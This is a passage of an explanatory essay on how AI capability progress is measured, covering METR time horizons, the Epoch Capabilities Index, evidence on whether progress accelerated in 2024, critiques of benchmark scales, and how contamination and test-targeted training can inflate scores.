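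The multiples are uncertain because they depend on the tasks used. The figure of 25 comes from METR's original set of 170 tasks, on which GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes. On the enlarged set, the same models had horizons of 3.5 and 214 minutes, a multiple of about 61. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. GPT-3 has no horizon on the new set, so nobody can recalculate the earlier step in the same way.

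The same multiple in time horizon may also represent more improvement at some task lengths than at others. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated how hard each of METR's tasks is for AI instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the time humans take. They found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, then rises by a nearly constant amount each time the task length doubles. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4's horizon was near the start of the 2-to-30-minute range, so part of its successors' lead required little improvement. From 2025 onward, the leading models had horizons beyond that range.

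### Why horizons above 16 hours are unreliable

The long time horizons estimated for models in 2026 depend on few tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take 8 hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just 5 of those. None takes more than 30 hours. Once a model succeeds on most of the long tasks, METR has little evidence of the task length at which its success rate would fall to half, and the estimate begins to depend on the shape of the curve fitted to the results.

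In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By early March, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, though its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

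Oddly, a model can do better on METR's tasks and get a shorter estimated time horizon. METR's curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, yet models occasionally fail them. The curve can fit these failures only by becoming flatter everywhere, which raises the task length at which it predicts 50% success. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

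METR's correction of March 2026 addressed one source of this flatness, a penalty on steep curves that had made every curve slightly too shallow and the horizons of strong models too long. Other reasonable choices also tend to lower recent figures. When METR left out the 34 publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and METR suspects that they suit Opus 4.6 because it is good at optimization. The human times are also uncertain. METR calculates that four-fifths of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length. Correcting for this noise might shorten Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR stresses that this estimate is very uncertain.

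The estimated growth rate is much more robust than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons and their doubling time, allowing for uncertain human times and failed human attempts. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that changes every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the slope of the trend. METR may have assigned its stronger professionals to the harder tasks, which would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not rule this out.

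By June 2026 METR could no longer find the limits of the best models. It tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had tried. METR (2026) concluded that it could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities with these tasks, but that the results were consistent with progress roughly on the existing trend. Others have instead estimated time horizons by converting index scores into hours, which means guessing how a model would do on tasks it has never attempted. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that at 80% reliability these conversions give horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI reports for its own internal research work.

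### Whether progress has sped up

Both scales suggest that models began to improve faster in 2024. METR found that horizons doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, every 131 days from 2023 onward, and every 89 days from 2024 onward. An apparent acceleration can arise by chance, especially with only a dozen or so record-setting models, so Epoch AI tested whether this one was real.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, examined four measures:

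- the Epoch Capabilities Index, with an added score for GPT-3.5 that extends it back to March 2022;
- METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale, so that steady doubling appears as a straight line;
- a mathematics index that Epoch AI built from several benchmarks, ranging from school competition problems to research-level FrontierMath;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems.

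Epoch AI fitted eight candidate curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, meaning a constant rate of progress. Another used two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. A third was a line that could bend once. The other five curved upwards. From mildest to strongest, they were a line with a slight logarithmic bend, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a specific date.

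Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later models, because a flexible curve nearly always fits known data better than a straight line, even when its extra bends only follow noise. For the capabilities index, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the curve's error on models from the following six months. It then added the next model to the data and repeated the process until the data ran out. The best curve was the one with the smallest average error. Epoch AI also dropped individual models or stretches of data to check whether the best curve changed.

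It also prepared the data in four ways, which answers Lewis's objection that splitting one improvement into many releases makes progress look faster. Two of the versions record the best available score for each day, so a month with many releases counts no more than a month with none. The main conclusions were the same in all four versions.

Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures, with WeirdML the exception. On those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the upward curves did nearly as well on particular measures, so the study does not establish an exact rate or whether progress sped up once or kept accelerating. The test was also not completely blind, because Epoch AI chose the curves after it knew that reasoning models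 had arrived.

In an update using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved by 14 index points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. The first reasoning models also brought an immediate jump. In mid-September 2024, the trend line for reasoning models was already almost 5 points above the line for non-reasoning models, which is about nine months of progress at the older pace.

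The cause of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. Around the time models began writing out their reasoning, companies also expanded reinforcement learning and let models use much more computing power for each answer, and Epoch AI does not claim to separate their effects. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which looked for a single change of pace, dated it to April 2024 on the index and October 2024 on METR's horizons. The April date is five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. So few models set records that year that the date could easily be off by some months, but it leaves room for explanations other than written-out reasoning. Some critics attribute the acceleration to the measures themselves.

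### How broad the gains are

WeirdML is relevant to Newport's argument that training after GPT-4 brought gains on particular tests without broad improvement. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI notes that companies have not focused their recent training on such conditions. Scores rose in a straight line throughout. This is some evidence that models kept improving on work they had not been specially trained for, but that the faster progress seen elsewhere since 2024 did not extend to it. The evidence is thin because the benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change in pace.

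Epoch AI warns against generalizing from the other three measures, which draw mainly on mathematics and programming. In those fields, a computer can check the answers and companies have explicitly aimed for improvement. Progress may not have sped up where answers are harder to check.

METR found that time horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but those for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived images poorly. For making coffee in the real world, METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, at about two minutes. However, METR found that horizons in the other domains also grew exponentially, so a short horizon in one kind of work is not by itself evidence that progress has been narrow.

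In November 2026 METR published new measurements of public models' abilities relevant to AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The tests added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people much longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that on the new chart GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. A 40-hour horizon would be at the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast. The human times for the longest tasks are estimates, which was also a weakness of the earlier measurements.

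Models did poorly on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its own researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more creative tests and said the results did not surprise him. Because these tasks are new, the results show where models stood in late 2026 but not how quickly they had been improving. Models may have been much further from designing a useful test a year earlier, and a count of zero would not show that progress.

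## Whether the size of a gain can be measured

Few people who follow AI deny that the models have improved since 2022. They disagree about how much, and two essays from 2026 argue that test scores cannot settle this. Lizka Vaintrob (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, made the case against single benchmarks in February. In August, Gregory Lewis extended it to the Epoch index and METR's time horizons in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. The core of the argument has four steps:

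1. To call a new model "a big leap" or "a small step" is to make a claim about the size of an improvement.
2. Comparing sizes requires a scale on which equal differences in number stand for equal differences in ability.
3. Test scores put models in order of ability, but they do not provide such a scale.
4. Test scores alone therefore cannot show whether an improvement was big or small.

If the argument is sound, nobody can infer from a flattening curve that progress is nearing a limit, or from a steepening one that it is accelerating rapidly.

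### Order, differences and ratios

An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing positions in a race. The winner may have beaten the runner-up by a tenth of a second and the runner-up may have beaten the next person by a minute, but the positions are still 1, 2 and 3. Numbering them 1, 10 and 500 would give the same information.

On an interval scale, equal numerical differences represent equal differences in the thing measured. On a Celsius thermometer, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. Ratios have no meaning because the zero is a convention. 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, and in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50. Multiplying every value by a positive number and adding a constant, as the conversion to Fahrenheit does, preserves comparisons between differences.

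A ratio scale also has a true zero, as length, weight and elapsed time do. Four hours is twice as long as two hours, and the ratio is the same in minutes.

Common claims about AI need different scales:

| Claim | Scale it needs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4. | Ordinal |
| Progress has slowed down, or sped up. | Interval |
| GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by more than GPT-4 improved on GPT-3. | Interval, or at least a way to put gaps in order |
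| The new model is twice as capable. | Ratio |

A benchmark score is on a ratio scale, since a model that solves 20 problems has solved twice as many as one that solves 10. But it is a problem to treat ratios of scores as ratios of ability, and Lewis points out that nobody does this with people. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to call that pupil 50% better.

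### One comparison in four units

Suppose that one company's model improves from 50% to 75% on a benchmark, while a rival's improves from 90% to 95%. The answer to which improved more depends on the unit:

| Unit | From 50% to 75% | From 90% to 95% | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 25 | 5 | 50% to 75%, by a factor of five |
| Errors | halved | halved | equal |
| Odds of success | 1:1 to 3:1, a factor of 3 | 9:1 to 19:1, a factor of 2.1 | 50% to 75% |
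| Chance of ten right answers in a row | 0.1% to 5.6% | 35% to 60% | 90% to 95%, in percentage points |

The last row assumes that each answer is right or wrong independently of the others.

Each of these units suits some purpose. Someone who has to correct a model's mistakes cares about the number of errors, and both models halved it. Someone who wants an agent to carry out ten steps unsupervised cares about the last row, where the model that went from 90% to 95% gained far more. The Epoch index comes closest to the third row because its formula uses the logarithm of the odds. If both scores came from the same benchmark, the rise from 50% to 75% would add about 1.5 times as many index points as the rise from 90% to 95%.

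All four units agree that 75% is better than 50% and that 95% is better than 90%. They disagree only about the distances.

### Why a benchmark's points are not equal steps

Vaintrob describes the typical benchmark as a grab-bag of tasks with a simple scoring rule, such as the share completed. How much improvement a point represents therefore depends on which tasks are chosen. If many tasks are of nearly the same difficulty, a model that rises slightly past that level gains many points at once. In a range of difficulty with few tasks, a much larger improvement may hardly change the score. Vaintrob compares a benchmark to a funhouse mirror that stretches some parts of a figure and compresses others, and doubts that anyone understands the distortion well enough to undo it.

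Vaintrob's example is FrontierMath, which has 300 problems in its three main tiers. A gain of 20 percentage points means the new model solved 60 more problems. It may be better at mathematics in general, or it may have acquired one skill that lets it solve 60 similar problems. The score is the same in both cases, so researchers have to look at which problems the model solved. They are then using the benchmark as a set of test cases rather than as a measure of how much the model improved.

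Even the ranking of two models can be uncertain. One model might solve 40% of the ordinary FrontierMath problems and 20% of the hardest tier, while another solves 60% and 5%. Which model is better at mathematics then depends on how much weight the hardest problems deserve. Vaintrob thought two of Google's Gemini 3 models differed in this way.

Vaintrob suspects that different benchmarks are distorted in similar ways, which would make the distortions less likely to cancel out when many benchmarks are combined. Benchmark writers want to tell current models apart, so they tend to choose tasks near those models' level. Twenty benchmarks with the same trend might then amount to only three independent pieces of evidence. The figure is a guess, and Vaintrob disclaims any real background in statistics, but the concern applies directly to the Epoch index.

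A trend that has stayed straight on a warped scale might still predict future scores well. But someone could correctly forecast that models will reach 80% next year without knowing how much more able a model at 80% is than one at 60%.

### How the assumed curve spaces the index

Epoch AI says a 10-point jump on its index should in theory be equally "impressive" whether it is from 100 to 110 or from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about won't necessarily rise in proportion to the index.

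Lewis objects that these equal steps come from the curve Epoch AI chose. On the index's S-shaped curve, rises from 50% to 73%, 73% to 88% and 88% to 95% on any one benchmark are equal steps in capability. On a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the rise from 88% to 95% would be less than a third as large as the rise from 50% to 73%.

The two shapes fit the data almost equally well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method behind the index, fitted both to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The S-curve accounted for 86.4% of the variation in scores and the clipped straight line for 86.8%. Ho and colleagues preferred the S-curve because they expected benchmarks to become too easy gradually rather than at a sudden cut-off.

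Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem. Index scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so charts of the two look much alike. Another curve would change small comparisons, such as whether Gemini 3.1 improved on Gemini 3 by more than o3-pro improved on o3, but it would still show the long rise.

He worries more about the assumption that all benchmarks share one curve. Epoch AI moves and stretches the curve to match each benchmark's difficulty and slope, but keeps its basic shape the same for science questions, visual puzzles and software repairs. Without that assumption, the scores determine the order of the models, but not the distances between them. Suppose going from 150 to 160 really took twice as much improvement as going from 140 to 150. Models could still get the observed scores if the curves for the harder benchmarks had a slightly different shape from those for the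 easier ones.

The index also depends on which abilities the benchmarks test. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Including more image tests would therefore favour Google, and including more programming tests would favour Anthropic. Even splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight.

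To see how much the choice of benchmarks mattered, Ho and colleagues refitted the index 100 times, leaving out a random share of the benchmarks each time. The typical estimate of the pace of improvement hardly changed, and 95% of the estimates were within about a fifth of the original. The upward trend therefore cannot come from a small group of benchmarks. The test cannot detect a bias shared by all the benchmarks, which is the kind Vaintrob worries about.

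Lewis's last objection is that ability might not rise in proportion to success at answering test questions, in mathematics for instance. This objection would remain even if researchers, with great effort, selected only benchmarks that all separate models equally sharply. A simpler formula, the Rasch model, would then give a true interval scale, on which each step multiplied the odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every benchmark. But the scale would still measure success at answering the questions, not the underlying ability.

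### Why one measure looks straight and the other exponential

A chart of the Epoch index since late 2024 is nearly a straight line, which suggests steady improvement, while a chart of time horizons in hours curves steeply upwards, suggesting that improvement is accelerating. Lewis argues that these are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes.

According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points on the index corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. If a model had a one-hour horizon and three successors each scored 5 points more than the last, their horizons would be about 2, 4 and 8 hours. Ho and colleagues tested the relationship by fitting a straight line between capability scores and the logarithm of the horizon for about 60% of the models. The line accounted for 85% of the variation among the remaining models.

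The same thing happens within METR's own data. Lewis compared each model's horizon with the share of METR's tasks it completed, and found that the horizon roughly doubled with every additional 6 percentage points. For the same models and tasks, a plot of the share would rise gently, while a plot of the horizon in hours rises exponentially.

Lewis then asks what follows if an hour of horizon is literally a unit of ability. After METR's March 2026 correction, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, had a horizon of 719 minutes. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so on this reading one update to an existing model was a greater advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

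The gain is much smaller on the index, where Opus 4.6 scores 5 points above Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.5 scores 24 points above GPT-4, according to Epoch AI. The update was therefore about a fifth as large as the progress from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. The ratio is about the same in doublings of METR's horizon, which doubled 6.4 times between GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, and Opus 4.5, then 1.3 times with the update. The strange conclusion comes from counting the horizons in minutes rather than doublings.

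Lewis admits that this may be a "cheap shot". Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend, estimates for horizons that long are very uncertain, and on the 80% horizon the update was only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. But the same problem would arise with other models, because whenever a quantity keeps doubling, its latest doubling adds as much as everything before it.

Lewis suggests that doublings might be the better unit because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for that person. A multiplication that takes an adult a second may take a child a minute, and a graduate-level problem that takes a mathematician an hour may take that adult weeks of study. Psychologists commonly use formulas of this kind to model how long people take to answer test questions. METR also found that its own engineers completed tasks from its codebase about ten times faster than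 the outsiders it hired to set the task times. The length of a "two-hour task" therefore depends on the skill of the people who attempt it. If Lewis is right, steady improvement in ability would by itself produce exponentially growing time horizons.

He does not claim to have proved this. Time may be the most important aspect of ability, and people's impressions may compress large differences, as their eyes and ears do with light and sound. But anyone who accepts that must also apply it to people. A child who goes from times tables to a doctorate in mathematics would have become many thousands of times better at the subject, and an AI system could be a thousand times better than the average expert and still be far below the best.

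The choice of unit determines which jump between generations of GPT looks larger. On METR's original task set, the horizon grew by about 5 minutes from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by about 133 minutes from GPT-4 to GPT-5, making the later jump about 25 times as large. Measured in doublings, the earlier jump was slightly larger, at 5.2 against 4.6. The capability scores of Ho and colleagues make the later jump about 1.6 times as large, although they warn that their data on early models are sparse. Many people were more impressed by the earlier jump. Like Lovely, Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later jump less noticeable. Lewis replies that the spacing of the scores depends on the formula, so there was little reason to expect it to match people's impressions.

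### Whether sharper tests produced the acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI found that progress sped up in 2024 on the index, on METR's time horizons and on a set of mathematics benchmarks, but not on WeirdML. Lewis proposes that a change in the tests could have produced all three speedups, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it appears.

His explanation depends on how well a test can detect small differences between models. He gives the example of two job applicants, Alice and Bob, of whom Alice is 10% more productive. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will almost always choose Alice, while one who can detect only differences of 50% will choose Bob nearly as often, even though Alice's lead is the same in both cases. Similarly, models that improve at a steady pace may appear to speed up when they reach tests that detect smaller differences.

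The slopes in Epoch AI's formula are meant to correct for this, but they do so only if the formula describes the benchmarks well, which Lewis doubts. Many benchmarks released from 2024 onwards test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are especially good at. As these benchmarks were added to the index, a high score came to depend more on those abilities. Reasoning models could then rise quickly on the index even if their overall abilities were improving no faster than before. Lewis calls this "testing what you hope (or fear) you've taught", as distinct from teaching to the test.

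In the index's data, he found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. They were about twice as steep when he turned off a setting that holds the slopes down.

METR's task set also combines two kinds of task. About a quarter are very short single actions, and most of the rest are longer software projects. METR's chart of scores bends upwards at about the point where models have completed the short tasks and begin to succeed on the long ones. Long tasks magnify small differences in accuracy per step, so they should separate models more sharply. If a model's success rate on each step rises two points at a time, from 90% to 92%, 94% and 96%, its success rate on a 20-step task rises by increasing amounts, from 12% to 19%, 29% and 44%. Lewis thinks this difference between short and long tasks explains why Opus 4.6 would have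 had a shorter estimated horizon if it had passed every short task.

WeirdML's results are also consistent with Lewis's explanation. It is a single benchmark that separates models less sharply, so it has no join at which the trend could bend. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts its results into the time a typical AI researcher would need without AI help. A single curve fits them well from June 2023 to February 2026, so expressing scores as human time does not by itself create an acceleration. Epoch AI's explanation is that companies have not trained models for WeirdML's unusual conditions. Both explanations predict a straight trend, so the WeirdML results do not support one over the other.

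The case is plausible but far from proved, as Lewis acknowledges. The newer benchmarks may distinguish more sharply between models, and the formula may correct for this properly. The older ones may have shallow slopes only because most of the models in the data are recent and score close to the maximum on them. If progress did speed up on the work that the newer tests cover, the acceleration would be real for anyone who does that work, even if it did not extend to other work.

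Chance is another possible explanation. Ho and colleagues looked for a single change of pace and found that the rate after April 2024 was 1.95 times the rate before. But when they ran their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. Epoch AI's later study used a stricter method, which makes a fluke less likely, but it relied on many of the same benchmarks. The size of the change also differs between measures. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts it at 90% on the index and 40% on time horizons.

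A reader of Lewis's essay suggested testing whether the acceleration was real by refitting the index with a different curve, or by scoring each model only on benchmarks older than the model. Lewis guessed that the acceleration would survive a new curve and shrink only slightly with older benchmarks. He would not take those results as proof that it was real, but if it disappeared, he would take that as strong evidence that it was not. This makes his explanation difficult to refute. He also granted that important abilities may depend more on reasoning at higher levels, in which case a shift of the tests towards reasoning would keep the index tracking those abilities.

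### Comparisons that need no exact scale

Two gains can be compared without an interval scale when one contains the other, because the order of the models then shows which is larger. The gain from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 includes the gain from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, so it must be the larger of the two on any scale that ranks the three models correctly. The order is also enough to show that the total gain since 2023 exceeds every single step within it. The gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 do not overlap, so the order of the models cannot show which was larger.

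Lewis accepts that scores can still rank models despite his criticism. As long as scores and ability tend to rise together, a model with a higher score is probably better. But the ranking can depend on how much reliability a person needs. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* reports that Opus 4.5 set a record on METR's 50% time horizon, but that its 80% time horizon was 27 minutes, compared with 32 minutes for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

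Lewis also accepts rough comparisons between gaps of very different sizes. Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and the second gap is plainly larger. People can see this without an agreed unit of democracy, but they would struggle to compare the gaps between Britain, Norway and Denmark.

Some claims about the pace of AI progress are easy to judge. GPT-4 and the GPT-4 Turbo of November 2023 were level on both the Epoch index and METR's time horizons. In less than six months of 2025, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5, the index rose by 8 points and the horizon more than tripled. Unless the tests missed some large improvement in GPT-4 Turbo, only an extremely distorted scale would show faster progress in the eight months between the two GPT-4 models than in the 2025 period. The gains in 2025 and 2026 are too close to compare in this way.

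Another reply is that some measures have natural units. Vaintrob is more comfortable with time horizons, studies of how much faster people work with AI, and the profits an AI agent earns, because minutes and dollars mean something outside the test. Vaintrob's post discloses a friendship with one of the people behind METR's time-horizon measure. Lewis agrees that the units are real but denies that they are units of ability. A sprint time measures speed well, and speed helps a footballer, but running 10% faster doesn't make a footballer 10% better at football.

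He considers money the least bad measure. What customers will pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is. Epoch AI has also said it hopes to find how much revenue a point on its index brings in. Revenue trends can mislead too, because revenue also depends on prices, competition and how many people have heard of the product. One reader of Lewis's essay agreed that revenue was a good number, but noted that if the trend continued, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

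Lewis has some hope for a better scale, and cites the history of temperature. Early thermometers disagreed because mercury and alcohol expand differently, and scientists arrived at the modern scale only after a long exchange between theory and measurement. AI researchers have no equivalent of the freezing and boiling points of water to check their instruments against. Another reader replied that even the modern scale does not suit every purpose. Cooling something by one degree is much harder near absolute zero than at room temperature, so an engineer who cares about difficulty would not treat the two degrees as equal.

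Lewis and Vaintrob both recommend asking narrower questions until someone finds a better scale. Lewis would judge whether AI has become a serious danger to computer security by looking at the number of attacks, the price of insurance and reported vulnerabilities. Vaintrob suggests showing how much better a new model is by putting its answers next to those of an old one.

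## Whether benchmark scores overstate ability

Even a correct ranking of models is informative only if the scores reflect ability. A model's score can rise without a matching gain in ability if its training data included the test questions, if its developers trained it with the test in mind, or if the test counts a success that the model cannot repeat. Any of these would make progress look larger on benchmarks than it feels to users.

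### Test questions in the training data

Developers pretrain models on text from the internet, where most benchmarks are also available. If a benchmark's questions or answers end up in a model's training data, researchers call the benchmark contaminated for that model. The model may then answer a question from memory even if it could not solve a similar one it had never seen. Contamination can happen without anyone intending to cheat. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that people quickly copy a new benchmark into code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets, so excluding the original file from the training data does not keep the questions out.

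A developer can look for contamination by searching the training data for text from the benchmark. The same paper cites a 2020 search of GPT-3's training data, which flagged over 90% of the examples in some benchmarks, and a 2023 search of the data for Meta's Llama 2, which found significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU. These figures don't show how much contamination raised scores, because a match may contain a question without its answer, or only the article that a reading question is about. Searching for matching text also misses benchmark questions that appear in the training data in different words, which is known as soft contamination. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) argues that a good score may then show only that a model can handle small variations on what it has seen.

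Outsiders usually can't search the training data for test questions, so they compare scores instead, sometimes by writing a new version of an old test. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote roughly a thousand new problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a popular school arithmetic test. Some model families scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. The leading models of the time showed hardly any drop.

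Researchers can also use questions that appeared after a model's training ended. *LiveMedBench* (2026) did this with medical cases, and 32 of 38 models scored lower on the later cases than on the whole set. The largest drop was 3.99%. The whole set included the later cases, so the gap between earlier and later cases was somewhat larger. Contamination may not explain the whole gap. Medical knowledge changes, so a model may fail a recent case because its knowledge is out of date.

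A more direct check is to ask a model for something it could hardly know without having seen the material. SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems on which GPT-5 scored 65%, comes from public projects. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that models given only the written description of a bug, without any of the code, named the file containing it with up to 76% accuracy, compared with up to 53% on other projects. The 53% shows that models can often guess the file from the description, and the gap between the two figures suggests that memory also helps. Finding the file is only the first step in fixing a bug, but a model that remembers the file may also remember something of the fix.

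Test questions that models have not seen in training are becoming harder to find. Some leading models of late 2026 were trained on data from as recently as June, which leaves only a few months of later material to test them on. A published training cutoff can also mislead, because developers may use newer data in post-training. Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining data ended in September 2025, but its post-training data ended in May 2026. Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, do not state a cutoff in the sources that *Beyond Passing Tests* examined. In November, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reported that contamination had worsened sharply within a month and had reached base models, which have had only pretraining.

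Testers have responded by keeping questions secret. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent firm that tests models, gave private tests more weight in its Intelligence Index in September "to prevent gaming". In October it raised the share of the index based on private questions or answers to 60%. The top five models after that revision still came from Anthropic and OpenAI, but Artificial Analysis reported that the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download now or will soon be able to) grew from 3 points to 12.

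Public questions may have contributed more to the earlier scores of open-weight models. The revision also added harder tasks, which could have widened the gaps between models' scores for other reasons. But the first explanation fits the other studies. The leading models' scores barely dropped on the fresh arithmetic problems, while the open-weight Kimi-K2 and GLM series lost the most on recent medical cases.

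Contamination seems to distort comparisons between companies more than the total gain since 2022. It can exaggerate progress only if newer models benefit from it more than older ones did, and GPT-3's training data already contained a lot of benchmark text. The effects researchers have measured are mostly a few percentage points, while the gains are often tens of points. If the reported deterioration of late 2026 continues, this conclusion may no longer hold for the newest models.

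### Training aimed at tests

A developer can raise a benchmark score even if no questions leak into the training data. Suppose a company tries many mixtures of training data and keeps whichever does best on a set of well-known benchmarks. Some of the mixtures it keeps will make the model more able in general, but others will teach it only the format, subject matter and typical tricks of those benchmarks. After many rounds, the score may have risen much more than the model's ability. Epoch AI calls an extreme form of this "benchmaxxing", where developers put high scores first while their models lag at the abilities the benchmarks are meant to measure. Companies can also target leaderboards based on users' votes.

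Reinforcement learning creates a similar problem without anyone intending it. It is easiest to apply to tasks whose answers a computer can check, and benchmark writers prefer those tasks too. Training and testing therefore concentrate on the same subset of the tasks people want models to do, so benchmark scores can rise quickly while advice, editing or planning improves more slowly.

MirrorCode, a programming benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, shows how much a precise target can help. Few employers could describe a job as completely as the benchmark does. A model must rebuild an existing program from its documentation. It can't read the original code, but it can run the original any number of times and compare the results with its own version's. Models rebuilt one program whose original has about 16,000 lines, which Tom Adamczewski, who created the benchmark, guesses would take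 an experienced engineer several weeks without AI. He says in an Epoch AI podcast that models can keep going for so long because the task specifies exactly what the program has to do, so they can gauge their progress.

There is some evidence that training models on checkable tasks also improves their work on tasks they have not practised. Models have become better at Epoch AI's puzzles from a game whose name it keeps secret, so developers are unlikely to have trained them on it. They also do nearly as well on MirrorCode in rare programming languages as in common ones. But both kinds of task still have answers that a computer can check, and Epoch AI considers it an open question how far the gains extend to tasks without such answers.

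A model's average score can also rise while its performance on some tasks falls. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, which replaced GPT-6.1 Sol in November 2026, scored 2 points higher than its predecessor on the Intelligence Index but 3 points lower on a separate index of coding agents. Most of the loss came from a 14-point drop on one test, where the new model was more likely to leave key facts out of its answers, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The larger GPT-6.2 Astra gained 5 points on the Intelligence Index and none on the coding index. A programmer who saw no improvement in Astra, or who found Sol worse, could have been right even though both models scored higher than their predecessors on the Intelligence Index.

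### Whether tests measure what they claim to

Benchmarks are often presented as tests of "reasoning" or "understanding". Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts applied this concept to AI by reviewing 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About half set out to measure an abstract ability whose definition was vague or disputed. Only 16% of the studies used statistical methods to compare models, so readers of the others could not tell whether a small lead was due to chance.

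The review also describes tests that measure another skill along with the intended one. For example, a benchmark may present a logic puzzle and require the answer in a particular format. A model that solves the puzzle but gets the format wrong receives no credit, so its score understates its reasoning. If the next model has learned the format, it scores higher even if it reasons no better. The second score may be accurate, but the difference between the two exaggerates the improvement in reasoning.

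Wrong answer keys are another source of error. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 collection of expert questions, and found 16 whose official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. A model that answered all 99 questions correctly would score about 84%, so these errors make strong models look weaker than they are. A score well above 84% on the same questions would be suspicious, because the model would have to match some of the wrong answers.

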